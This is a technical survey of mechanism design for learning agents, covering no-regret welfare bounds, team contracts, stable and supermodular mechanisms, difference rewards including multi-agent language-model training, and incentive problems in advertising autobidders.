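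None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other hardness results rested until OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, with n variables grows at least as fast as 2 to the power cn for some positive constant c. Computational Complexity's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the new algorithm's exponent grows only in proportion to n log log n/√(log n), which for large n is smaller than any fixed positive multiple of n.

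Finer results on approximate equilibria do need an assumption of this type, but most use a separate one, PPAD-ETH, that a basic problem in PPAD takes nearly exponential time. In games with payoffs between 0 and 1, fast algorithms can find strategies from which neither of two agents could gain more than about 0.31 by switching, and none of three more than about 0.5, but the guarantees weaken as agents are added. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some such decline is unavoidable under PPAD-ETH: for any fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, there is a number of agents at which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in every game. Deng and colleagues note that the refutation does not contradict PPAD-ETH, which already allows for savings as small as those of the new algorithms.

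*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026), published a month before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, proved a lower bound on the time needed to find approximate equilibria in two-player games. It also proved a similar bound for a cooperative guessing problem called a free game. The free-game bound assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it is no longer supported. The equilibrium bound assumes PPAD-ETH and a further conjecture that, according to Deng and colleagues, OpenAI has since proved. PPAD-ETH has not been refuted, but there is now less reason to be confident in it because it is the same kind of guess as the hypothesis that failed. All these bounds concern the hardest games of a given size, and a small market may be easy to solve.

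### What low regret guarantees

Agents that never settle still leave a record of what they did, and if their regret is low, that record has a useful property. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions under which no agent could do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. If a is a combination drawn from the distribution, and a₋ᵢ is the part of it chosen by everyone except agent i, then

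E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]

must hold for every agent i and every fixed action a′ᵢ. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, but in a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise independently. In a coarse correlated equilibrium their actions may be linked, as they are when agents keep reacting to one another.

No-regret learning leads to coarse correlated equilibria almost by definition. The frequency of each combination of actions over many rounds can be treated as its probability. Agent i's expected payoff under this distribution is the average payoff it earned, and playing any fixed action instead would have raised that average by at most its average regret. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching to a fixed action, so the distribution approaches the set of these equilibria as every agent's average regret goes to zero.

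Suppose the client in the inspection game chooses whether to inspect, and the supplier chooses whether to cut corners. The client wins 1 from the supplier if it inspects a bad delivery or leaves a good one uninspected, and loses 1 otherwise. If play cycles evenly through the four combinations, both agents average zero, and each would also have averaged zero by always taking either action. Neither therefore has any regret, even though in every round one of them would have preferred to act differently. The average strategies here form a Nash equilibrium, as they do for no-regret learners in any two-player zero-sum game. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) points out that this is not true of games in general.

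Low regret is also much easier to achieve than equilibrium. One method keeps a weight on each action and raises the weights of actions that did well. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) bounds this method's expected average regret by 2h√(ln k/T), where payoffs lie between 0 and h, k is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. With eleven possible bids, payoffs up to 10 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.31 per round. The agent has to know what each bid would have earned, but it does not need a model of how its rivals behave. It also has to randomise, because an opponent that can predict a deterministic learner's next action can make that action worthless every time.

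### Welfare in a first-price auction

Low regret is sometimes enough to keep welfare above a bound. Consider a repeated auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Let v be the highest value that any bidder places on the item, and pₜ the winning bid in round t. The bidder with value v could have bid v/2 every time. In rounds where v/2 would have won, it would have gained v/2. In rounds where v/2 would have lost, somebody else bid at least v/2, so pₜ was at least v/2. In both cases, bidding v/2 would have gained at least v/2 − pₜ. A bidder without regret did at least as well on average, so

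average gain ≥ v/2 − average price.

Welfare is the bidders' gains plus the seller's revenue, which is the price. The other bidders do not lose on average, because they have no regret either and could have bid zero. Adding the average price to both sides therefore shows that average welfare is at least v/2, half the best possible. If the bidders have some regret, the bound falls by the sum of their average regrets. If three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4, welfare averages at least 5 in the long run, whether or not the bids settle.

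A better comparison raises the bound. A bidder that doesn't regret any fixed bid doesn't regret any random mixture of bids either. Let it draw a bid b between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with density 1/(v − b). Against a winning bid of p, its expected gain is at least

The integral ∫ (v − b) · 1/(v − b) db from b = p to b = (1 − 1/e)v equals (1 − 1/e)v − p.

The rest of the argument is unchanged, and welfare averages at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible.

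The truthful second-price auction has no such guarantee, because agents can have no regret in one of its bad equilibria. For example, an hour of computing time may be worth 10 to A and 0.1 to B, the only bidders. If A keeps bidding 0 and B keeps bidding 11, B always wins, and welfare is 1 per cent of the best possible. If no agent ever bids more than its value, however, average welfare is guaranteed to be at least half the best possible. The winning bid is then never higher than the welfare created in that round, so the agent with the highest value, v, could have gained an average of at least v minus the average welfare by always bidding v. Because it has no regret, its actual average gain is at least that much. That gain cannot exceed the average welfare, so the average welfare must be at least v/2.

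The first-price auction does not give bidders an incentive to bid truthfully, but its welfare bound holds for every group of no-regret learners, including those that sometimes overbid. In some advertising auctions, bids move chaotically while welfare stays above a bound, so an auction can be stable in one sense and very unstable in another.

### When agents come and go

The bound depends on how long the top bidder has had to learn. Suppose the top bidder always has a value of 10, but every L rounds a newcomer replaces it and starts learning from scratch with eleven possible bids. If the other bidders never bid above their values, only the newcomer's regret lowers the bound. Hartline's formula then guarantees average welfare of about 4.7 when L is 10,000, about 4.0 when L is 1,000, and about 1.9 when L is 100. When L is below 39, it guarantees nothing, though actual welfare may be much higher.

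Turnover also affects the agents that stay. A bidder may have low regret over a whole year because it did well in the months when its rivals were weak, and still have bid badly in the one month when it valued the items most. *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Thodoris Lykouris, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos, 2016) models games in which each agent has some chance, in every round, of being replaced by a newcomer whose preferences may be quite different. It assumes that agents have low adaptive regret, which means low regret over every stretch of time instead of only over the whole history.

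Under that assumption, they proved that welfare stays high in many classes of games even when turnover is frequent, and that it approaches the best possible in large markets. The difficulty is that one arrival could change everybody's ideal assignment, so no fixed action remains a good benchmark for long. They solved this by showing that some nearly ideal assignments change for only a few agents when one agent is replaced. This is one of the few results that combine a changing population, learning agents and a lower bound on performance, and it does not require the agents to report their types truthfully.

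### Contracts for teams that keep learning

A similar approach works for hidden effort. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, study a client who hires several agents and cannot see what they do. The contract gives agent i a fixed share αᵢ of the value of the result, and the client keeps the rest. Unlike the partners in Holmstrom's theorem, the agents do not have to divide the whole output among themselves.

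Their strongest result is for work with diminishing returns, where an agent's contribution stays the same or shrinks as others do more, such as several agents looking for bugs in the same program. Starting from any contract with a pure Nash equilibrium, a fast algorithm produces a new contract under which every coarse correlated equilibrium gives the client at least a constant fraction of what the original equilibrium did. The client does not need to know where the agents' learning will lead, or whether it will settle.

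The main step is to scale up the agents' shares of the output, and a simple case shows why this helps. Suppose each agent chooses only whether to work, and under the old contract a team S works in equilibrium and produces output f(S). If agent i has share αᵢ and adds mᵢ to that output, its cost of working is at most αᵢmᵢ, since otherwise it would stop. Now suppose every share is doubled. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agent i cannot gain by switching to always working. Switching would raise its cost by at most αᵢmᵢ, and it would receive 2αᵢ times the extra output, so the extra output must average at most mᵢ/2.

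With diminishing returns, the contributions mᵢ add up to at most f(S), so adding the whole team to whatever the agents are already doing would raise output by at most f(S)/2. Output would then be at least f(S), so average output must already be at least f(S)/2. Suppose the old shares came to a quarter of the output, so that the client kept three quarters of f(S). After the shares are doubled, the client keeps half of an output that averages at least f(S)/2. That is at least f(S)/4, or a third of what it had before. If the old shares came to half or more, doubling them would leave the client with nothing, so the general proof needs a further argument.

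The guarantee covers the client's profit, not welfare, and it depends on diminishing returns. For a somewhat wider class of output functions, called XOS, in some cases no contract can ensure that even the pure Nash equilibria are all good for the client. Tasks that depend on one another are also a problem. If a job is worth something only when both a planner and a coder do their parts, neither agent earns anything by working alone, so doing nothing is an equilibrium however the client divides the proceeds.

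### Whether low regret protects the learner

All these bounds assume that the agents keep their regret low, but an agent may earn more by exploiting others that do. Hartline reviews results on a learner that faces a more strategic opponent. If the opponent commits to one strategy, the learner comes to play its best response. An opponent that varies its behaviour can sometimes earn more than it could by committing to any one strategy. For example, a seller might give items away for a while, so that the learner profits from bidding high, and then raise the price before the learner lowers its bids.

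Swap regret is a stricter standard than ordinary regret, and keeping it low limits how much an opponent can exploit a learning agent. It compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by replacing one action with another every time, for example by bidding 5 whenever it bid 8. If the agent's average swap regret goes to zero, an opponent can do no better in the long run than by committing to a single strategy. Hartline describes a general method for turning any ordinary no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one, so an agent's owner can have this protection without knowing the other agents' payoffs.

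## Rules designed so that learning agents settle where intended

No simple learning rule settles in every game, but a designer only needs agents to settle in the games that the designer's rules create.

### Outcomes that learners can rest on

*Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics* (Cabrales and Serrano, 2011) assumes little about how agents learn. In each round, every agent has some chance of revising the message it sends to the mechanism. It may switch to any message that does at least as well as its current one against the others' current messages, and it never looks further ahead. Play has settled once it enters a set of message combinations that it never leaves and that all produce the same outcome. In the simplest version, the agents know one another's preferences but the designer does not.

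Suppose five agents must choose Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday to close a shared server. Each agent's first choice gets two points and its second choice gets one, and the designer wants the day with the most points to win. Three agents rank Monday first, then Wednesday, then Tuesday. The other two rank Tuesday first, then Wednesday, then Monday. Monday should win, with 6 points against 5 for Wednesday and 4 for Tuesday. If the first three agents then move Tuesday above Wednesday but still rank Monday first, Tuesday has 7 points and should win instead.

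No mechanism can make these agents settle on Monday in the first case and Tuesday in the second. Once play has settled on Monday, any change of message by one agent must either leave Monday in place or lead to a day that agent likes less, because otherwise the agent would sometimes make the change. The first three agents prefer Monday to both other days before and after they change their minds, so they gain no reason to move. The other two like Monday least, so neither can change the day by changing its message. Play therefore stays on Monday.

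The points rule fails a condition called quasimonotonicity. Suppose a rule selects outcome a, and preferences then change, but every outcome that an agent ranked strictly below a is still strictly below a for that agent. A quasimonotonic rule must still select a. Cabrales and Serrano proved that learners of this kind can settle on a rule's outcomes only if the rule is quasimonotonic. With at least three agents, the condition is also sufficient, provided that each agent always has some outcome it likes less than the selected one, which the mechanism can use to punish that agent.

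Their proof constructs a mechanism in which every agent announces everybody's preferences and an outcome. If all agree, the mechanism carries out that outcome. If only one agent dissents, it can name a different outcome, but the mechanism grants this only if the outcome would leave the dissenter worse off according to the preferences the others announced. Otherwise the mechanism punishes the dissenter. An agent therefore gains by dissenting only when the others' announcement is false. If several agents disagree, a numbers game decides which agent gets its favourite outcome, and the agents eventually drift into agreement. Cabrales and Serrano cite a laboratory experiment with a similar mechanism, in which people reached the intended outcome about 80 per cent of the time.

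### Why settling requires incentive compatibility

Agents with different owners usually don't know one another's preferences. Cabrales and Serrano also study this case. In their model, each agent knows its own type, has fixed beliefs about the others' types, and switches to messages that do at least as well on average given those beliefs. The designer wants play to settle on a rule f that assigns an outcome to every combination of types. Cabrales and Serrano prove that this is possible only if f is Bayesian incentive-compatible.

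Suppose f is not incentive-compatible, so that an agent of one type would gain on average from the outcomes f gives to another type. The agent could get those outcomes by copying the other type's message. Because it adopts every improvement with some probability, it will eventually copy that message and change the outcome, so play had not settled on f. The seller in Myerson's example, who gains by overstating what the object is worth to him, would find the false claim by trial and keep making it.

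If stability means convergence to the intended outcomes, then it requires incentive compatibility. The agents need not literally report their types. They may settle on bids of half their values, as in the first-price auction, as long as a truthful mechanism could produce the same outcomes. The theorem does not apply if stability means a performance bound, which a first-price auction can provide even while bids keep changing.

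The theorem also assumes that agents don't learn about each other's types. To ensure this, Cabrales and Serrano assume that agents forget past outcomes, or that newcomers with the same preferences and beliefs replace them. If newcomers had different beliefs, f could stop being incentive compatible, and agents could then no longer settle on it.

Incentive compatibility alone is not enough for play to settle, partly because an agent may do equally well by lying. In the second-price auction, every winning bid earns an agent the same payoff, so the winner has no reason to keep bidding its true value, and if its bid drifts, its rivals' best bids may change too. Cabrales and Serrano show that for play to settle on a single combination of messages, f must make honesty strictly better than any lie.

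*Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information* (Cabrales, 1996) found the same weakness in a mechanism that relies on agents discarding strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Learners reach the equilibrium, then drift away from it by switching among replies with equal payoffs. In experiments with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, some groups of people similarly ended up in bad equilibria even though honesty was a dominant strategy.

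### Payments that pull reports together

A more practical approach keeps an existing incentive-compatible mechanism and changes its payments so that agents learn to report truthfully. *Supermodular mechanism design* (Mathevet, 2010) gives an example with two agents who share a service, whose level x the designer chooses. Agent 1 values it at θ₁x − x² and agent 2 at θ₂x + x²/2, where each type θ is private and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Total value is highest when x = θ₁ + θ₂.

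The payment scheme of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet makes honesty an equilibrium here and balances the budget. But suppose the agents overstate their types by b₁ and b₂ on average. If we ignore the requirement that reports stay between 0 and 1, agent 1's best reply is to understate by 2b₂, and agent 2's is to overstate by b₁. If both start by overstating by 0.1 and each replies to the other's last report, both overstate by 0.4 four rounds later. The limits on reports eventually stop the growth, but the agents then cycle forever.

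Mathevet's remedy is to add a payment to each agent i of

ρᵢrᵢ(rⱼ − 1/2),

where rᵢ is its own report, rⱼ is the other agent's, and ρᵢ is a number the designer chooses. If the other agent is honest, its report averages 1/2, so the extra payment averages zero whatever agent i reports. Honesty is therefore still an equilibrium. If the other agent overstates, however, agent i now earns more by overstating too. The best replies become (ρ₁ − 2)b₂ and (1 + ρ₂)b₁. With ρ₁ = 2.5 and ρ₂ = −0.5, each agent replies with half the other's error, and the errors die out.

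The new payments make the game supermodular, meaning that the higher the others' reports, the more an agent gains by raising its own. Learning in such games is easier to predict. Suppose nobody reports above some ceiling. Since best replies rise with the others' reports, nobody's best reply can exceed the best reply to that ceiling, so the ceiling comes down. A floor rises in the same way. The ceiling eventually reaches the highest equilibrium and the floor reaches the lowest. If there is only one equilibrium, a wide range of learning methods must end there.

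Mathevet proved that this conversion is possible for nearly any mechanism in which honest reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium, as long as an agent's gain is its value plus the money it receives. The main requirement is that one agent's report can reduce another's incentive to report high only by a limited amount, which is always true if there are finitely many types. The conversion doesn't change any agent's expected gain in equilibrium, so agents that were willing to take part still are. In *Finite Supermodular Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Taneva and Mathevet extended the method to cases where one agent's information affects what an outcome is worth to another.

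The conversion adds risk because each agent's payment now depends more on the others' reports. The designer also has to know the average type, since a wrong average would give agents a reason to lie even when the others were honest. The incentive to agree can also be too strong. With ρ₁ = 4 and ρ₂ = 1, each agent replies with twice the other's error. The game is still supermodular, but it now also has equilibria in which everybody reports 0 or everybody reports 1, and small errors lead the agents away from the honest equilibrium.

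### Rules that shrink every error

Healy and Mathevet (2012) conclude in *Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments* that the size of agents' reactions matters more than their direction. They call a mechanism contractive if, for some number ξ below 1, changing the messages that agents respond to by a distance d changes their best replies by at most ξd. A contractive mechanism has exactly one equilibrium. If ξ is 1/2 and every agent plays its best reply to the previous round, ten rounds cut the distance from equilibrium by a factor of more than a thousand.

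In the example of the shared service, ρ₁ = 1.5 and ρ₂ = −1.5 are enough. Each agent then replies with half the other's error in the opposite direction, so the errors still die out. The extra payments can also cancel exactly if each agent receives a further amount that depends only on the other's report. A supermodular version could not balance the budget here because it needs ρ₁ to be at least 2 and ρ₂ at least −1, which leaves a net payment from outside that varies with the reports. (With three or more agents, Mathevet showed, an efficient rule can have supermodular payments that balance.)

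Healy and Mathevet proved convergence for any learning method whose actions are eventually no further from equilibrium than the best replies to reasonably recent play. This includes replying to the average of the last five rounds, which fitted how people behaved in one of Healy's earlier experiments. If payoffs are also concave in an agent's own message, so that each further increase in the message adds less to the payoff, the result covers fictitious play, in which agents respond to the whole frequency distribution of past actions.

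Laboratory data support the view that the size of the penalty matters. Groves and John Ledyard's older mechanism for funding public goods penalises disagreement between participants' messages, with a parameter that sets the strength of the penalty. In one five-person experimental design, the mechanism becomes contractive when the parameter reaches 30 and supermodular only at 80. According to Healy and Mathevet, groups did not converge when the parameter was 1, converged very slowly at 10, and converged quickly from 30 upwards.

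Healy and Mathevet designed a contractive mechanism for choosing the level of a public good. Each agent submits the level it wants and a guess about its neighbour's request, and the mechanism provides the average of the requests. Each agent pays a price that depends on what the others submit, plus penalties for its own wrong guesses and for its neighbours' wrong guesses about it. In equilibrium the guesses are right, so nobody pays a penalty. The prices add up to the cost of the good, and at those prices everyone wants the same level. With at least five agents, a further adjustment balances the budget in every round, so nobody has to cover a deficit while the agents are learning.

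Each message needs its second number because, under some technical conditions, no mechanism that asks each agent for a single number can be contractive and also produce these outcomes. The guarantee also requires that the extra value of one more unit fall neither too slowly nor too quickly as the level rises, and that the designer know the limits on how fast it falls. If an agent's extra value hardly falls, a tiny change in price greatly changes the amount it wants, and no payments of this kind can control that reaction. Earlier theorems by the economists James Jordan and Taesung Kim rule out stable mechanisms of a broad class if preferences are unrestricted.

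Agents in a large network may not receive everyone's messages. *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018) presents contractive mechanisms in which each agent's allocation and tax depend only on its own message and its neighbours'. To divide a resource, each agent submits its demand and a set of stand-ins for everybody's demands. It pays a penalty unless its stand-in for a distant agent's demand equals a fixed fraction of the figure its neighbour reports for that agent. The reported demand therefore shrinks by the same factor at each step along the network, and the allocation rule scales it back up.

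The only equilibrium divides the resource efficiently, and the same broad class of learning methods reaches it. But each agent has to send one more number than there are agents, and the designer again needs limits on preferences. The taxes also balance only in equilibrium, so a platform might have to cover a deficit while the agents learn.

All these convergence results assume that agents react to past rounds without trying to influence later ones. An agent that knew how the others were learning might send a misleading message in one round to change their messages in the next, much as a seller can exploit a no-regret bidder. In equilibrium no agent gains by deviating for one round, but the mechanisms are not designed to prevent longer manipulations.

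### Paying agents to leave a bad equilibrium

Sometimes a game has a good equilibrium but the agents are stuck in a bad one, like the planner and the coder who both do nothing because neither earns anything by working alone. Suppose working costs each of them 1, and each earns 3 if both work. A mediator could promise each agent a bonus of 0.1 for working, plus a refund of its cost if it works alone. Each agent then gains at least 0.1 by working, whatever the other does. Once both work, the mediator pays only the bonuses.

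*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) shows that this approach works for any equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the agents are no-regret learners and can see each other's actions. The bonus can shrink with the agents' average regret, so the average payment per round goes to zero. A fixed total budget is not enough, however long the game lasts. A no-regret learner can still make some mistakes, and the total it can lose through them eventually exceeds any fixed budget, so it can ignore the payments and stay in the bad equilibrium.

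### Rewards for agents that share a designer

An organisation that builds all the agents can decide what each of them tries to maximise. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, ask which private rewards will lead a large group of agents, each learning by trial and reward, to a high value for the whole system. They argue that because the designer controls the agents' goals, it does not need auctions or other devices that elicit honesty.

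They propose that a private reward should be aligned with the total, or "factored", meaning that an agent can raise its own reward only by actions that do not lower the total. The reward should also be sensitive to the agent's own action, so that the agent can tell what its choice achieved.

Suppose ten agents choose between two servers. Server A slows down as it fills up, so it is worth 10 − n to each of its n users. Server B is worth 4 to each user, however many there are. An agent's marginal contribution is the total value to all ten agents minus what the total would be if that agent were absent and the others stayed where they were. For a user of B, it is always 4. A user of A receives 10 − n but reduces the value to each of the other n − 1 users by 1, so its marginal contribution is (10 − n) − (n − 1) = 11 − 2n.

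| Users of A | Value to each user of A | Marginal contribution of each user of A | Total for all ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 48 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 49 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 48 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 45 |
| 6 | 4 | −1 | 40 |

Suppose ten agents each choose between resource A, which gives each user a benefit of 10 minus its number of users, and resource B, which always gives 4. Selfish agents keep moving to A until it has five or six users. With five, a newcomer would get 4, the same as on B, and with six, nobody gains by leaving. The agents' total benefit is 45 with five users on A and 40 with six. If each agent's reward is instead its marginal contribution to that total, often called a difference reward, the agents stop moving to A when it has three users. Each of the three then receives a reward of 5, more than the 4 it would receive on B, while a fourth user would receive only 3. The total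 benefit is 49, the highest possible.

The difference reward is aligned because the amount subtracted does not depend on what the agent does. When one agent switches servers, its reward therefore changes by as much as the total. Each switch that raises an agent's reward also raises the total, and since there are finitely many arrangements, these switches must end. This argument requires agents to move one at a time. If all ten start on A and switch together, they all land on B, where each would gain by going back. In other problems, the moves may also end before the total is as high as it could be. If the planner and the coder are both idle, neither adds anything by working alone, so difference rewards leave them idle.

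The total would also be an aligned reward for every agent, but a less informative one. For an agent on B, the total ranges from 13 to 49 depending on what the other nine do, while its difference reward is always 4. With a hundred such pairs of servers, the total would also include noise from the 990 agents on the other pairs, all of which the difference reward removes. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) notes that rewarding each router in a large data network with the total would also require sending it the whole network's throughput at every step.

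A designer may calculate a difference reward by comparing the agent's action with a fixed alternative instead of with the agent's absence. Any fixed alternative keeps the reward aligned, but some make learning easier. Parkes (2004), in *On Learnable Mechanism Design*, describes an experiment by Wolpert and Tumer in which agents chose which nights to visit a bar that was dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. All the difference rewards worked better than giving each agent the shared total, and the agents did best when the designer compared each one's choice with an even spread of its visits over the week. However, according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, it is generally impossible for every agent's reward to be both aligned and dependent only on its own action.

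### The link with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

If the ten agents had different owners, the servers' operator could get the same result with a toll. Charging each user of A n − 1, the total loss it causes the others, would make its gain after the toll equal to its marginal contribution. With three users, the toll is 2, whereas a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism would charge each of them 3.

The charges differ because they use different benchmarks. One removes a user of A and keeps the other nine agents in place, with two on A and seven on B, for a total of 44. The other, used in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, rearranges the nine as well as possible, with three on A and six on B, for a total of 45. Neither benchmark depends on the agent's own action, so both give the agent the right incentive. Parkes points out that the two rewards coincide when an agent's action is a report to a mechanism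 that picks the best outcome, because the mechanism rearranges everyone else when the report is withdrawn.

The remaining difference is private information. The operator can set the toll only if it knows how much congestion costs each user. If only the users know this, the operator has to ask them and set payments that make honesty worthwhile. Parkes suggests combining the two approaches. In any Groves mechanism, the designer may add to an agent's payment any amount that depends only on the other agents' reports. Designers usually choose the amount that raises the most revenue, but they could instead choose the one that makes it easiest for a learning agent to see the effect of its own report.

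### Difference rewards for language models

Researchers have begun to use difference rewards to train groups of language models. These rewards are only numbers in a training program, so they need not add up to the team's output, and Holmstrom's theorem about sharing output does not apply. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers 69 papers on credit assignment in language model training, only six of which concern multiple agents. Some of these methods estimate an agent's contribution by leaving out its turn in a conversation.

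Working out what would have happened without each agent can take a lot of computation, since the models may have to generate a long text again each time. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes comparisons that need less computation, take account of each agent's role and often reuse text the models have already produced. The method is meant to stop free-riding, where an agent that adds little receives the same reward as its partners.

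*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) emphasises that an agent's contribution also depends on who else is in the team. The Shapley value can account for this by averaging an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. But this averaging can lose the alignment that makes difference rewards useful. Suppose two agents check a program, and each can look for easy bugs, worth 10 in all, or hard ones, worth 4. If both look for easy bugs, they find the same ones, and the total is 10. If one agent switches to hard bugs, the total rises to 14 and that agent's difference reward rises from 0 to 4. Its Shapley value falls from 5 to 4, because half of the average comes from the case where it works alone, in which easy bugs are worth more.

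## Advertising auctions in which learning agents bid

Online advertising is a working market in which most bidders are learning programs. Researchers have studied its incentives, stability and performance, though usually in separate models.

When somebody searches the web or opens a page, an auction decides which ads appear. An advertiser may take part in thousands of these auctions a day, so it usually gives a goal and some limits to an autobidder, a program that bids on its behalf. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) calls this the prevalent way of managing campaigns. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) says that all the major platforms offer programs that manage an advertiser's budget. Independent companies can also supply autobidders (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, 2024).

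The system therefore has three layers. The advertiser reports its limits, the autobidder turns them into bids, and the auction turns the bids into winners and prices. Common limits include a budget and a return-on-spend target, such as paying at most $2 per sale on average. Within these limits, the autobidder tries to maximise the total value it wins, whereas bidders in standard auction theory maximise value minus payment. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues suggest in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) that advertisers like such goals because they can check total spending and total sales for themselves.

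With this goal, bidding an item's true value is no longer the best strategy, even in a second-price auction. In an example from Paes Leme and colleagues, an autobidder must get at least one dollar of value per dollar spent. If it bids truthfully, it wins two ad slots worth $8 in total and pays $7. If it bids 7/6 of each slot's value, it also wins a third slot, worth $7, for $8. It then pays $15 in total for $15 of value, which just meets the requirement.

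The number 7/6 is a bid multiplier. Using the same multiplier for every slot is called uniform bidding, and it is the best strategy in second-price auctions when each slot is a tiny part of the total. This is because the autobidder should buy the slots that cost least per unit of value, and a multiplier of m wins exactly the slots priced below m times their value.

### Why an advertiser may mislead its own autobidder

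The advertiser's private information is now its budget or target, which it reports to the autobidder. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, call an auction auto-bidding incentive-compatible if an honest report is never worse for the advertiser than a false one, whichever equilibria the autobidders reach after each report. They prove that the second-price auction does not meet this condition.

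In the example, two advertisers with budgets of 20 and 49 compete for four slots. Each autobidder uses a single multiplier of at most 1, so it never bids more than a slot is worth. The table gives advertiser 1's bid first.

| Slot | Value to advertiser 1 | Value to advertiser 2 | Bids when advertiser 1 reports 20 | Bids when advertiser 1 reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 1.47 and 0.91 | 2.1 and 0.22 |
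| 2 | 40 | 20 | 28 and 18.2 | 40 and 4.35 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 21 and 22.75 | 30 and 5.43 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 | 14 and 91 | 20 and 21.74 |

If advertiser 1 honestly reports its budget of 20, multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91 form an equilibrium. Advertiser 1 pays 19.11 for slots 1 and 2, which are worth 42.1 to it, and cannot afford another 22.75 for slot 3. Advertiser 2 pays 35 for slots 3 and 4 and cannot afford another 28 for slot 2.

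If advertiser 1 reports 10, multipliers of 1 and 0.217 form an equilibrium. Advertiser 1 now wins slots 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1, for exactly 10. Advertiser 2 wins slot 4 for 20 and has 29 left, so it cannot afford slot 3, which would cost 30.

The smaller budget helps because it makes the first outcome impossible. To keep slot 2, advertiser 1 must bid at least 20 for it, since otherwise advertiser 2 could outbid it and pay for all three remaining slots. Advertiser 1's multiplier must then be at least 0.5, so it bids at least 15 for slot 3. To win slot 3, advertiser 2 must bid more than 15, which is 60 per cent of the slot's value to it. With that multiplier, it also bids more than 12.6 in total for slots 1 and 2. Advertiser 1 would have to pay this amount, which is more than its reported budget of 10.

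An honest report can also lead to 72.1 if the multipliers are 1 and 0.4. The false report therefore removes a worse outcome rather than creating a better one. However, multipliers of 0.49 and 1 are also an equilibrium under either report, and they leave advertiser 1 with only slot 1. Advertiser 2 could take that slot only by bidding more than the slot is worth. This equilibrium contradicts the argument by Alimohammadi and colleagues that 72.1 is the only possible outcome after the false report.

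In a model with very many small slots, Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that no truthful auction is auto-bidding incentive-compatible if it always sells the slot, treats bidders alike, and picks the same winner when all bids are multiplied by the same number. The first-price auction is not auto-bidding incentive-compatible either if autobidders can choose a different multiplier for each slot. With two advertisers, neither gains by lying if their values for the slots are closely enough aligned, which suggests that advertisers have less to gain from lying when competition is intense for every slot.

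The proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction still holds, but it concerns one auction and takes the other bids as given. An autobidder with a budget or target changes its bids in all its auctions when the price of one slot changes. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, attribute the problem to the same rule that makes the auction truthful, which is that the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Under this rule, a change in one advertiser's bids can alter its rivals' spending and set off a chain of adjustments. Even a bidder without a budget or target may therefore gain by bidding untruthfully if a rival has one.

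### First-price auctions and weaker definitions

First-price auctions pass the test if every autobidder has to bid uniformly. In the four-slot example, if advertiser 1 honestly reports 20, the multipliers are about 0.36 and 0.43. The two bids for slot 3 are then equal, and advertiser 1 gets about 45 per cent of that slot, for instance by winning it in 45 per cent of repeated auctions. Its total value is 55.7. If it reports 10 instead, it wins only slots 1 and 2, and its value falls to 42.1.

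The proof of the general result relies on winners paying their own bids. If a rival raises its multiplier, an advertiser may lose some slots, but it pays the same as before for those it keeps, so it still meets its limits. As a result, there is a single equilibrium, in which every multiplier is as high as the limits allow. Suppose one advertiser reports a larger budget. The old multipliers still satisfy everyone's limits, so no multiplier falls in the new equilibrium. The other advertisers had already reached either their limits or the highest multiplier, and none of them can win more slots. Only the advertiser with the larger budget can win more, so it has no reason to understate its budget.

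However, uniform bidding is not the best strategy in a first-price auction, because an autobidder does better by bidding just enough to win each slot. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that an advertiser could get around the restriction to uniform bidding by splitting its campaign into several with different limits.

Li and Tang also find that first-price auctions with uniform bidding avoid most of the problems they identify in second-price auctions. In November 2021, Google moved its AdSense auctions for content, video and games from second-price to first-price, but not those for search and shopping. Li and Tang offer their results as a possible explanation.

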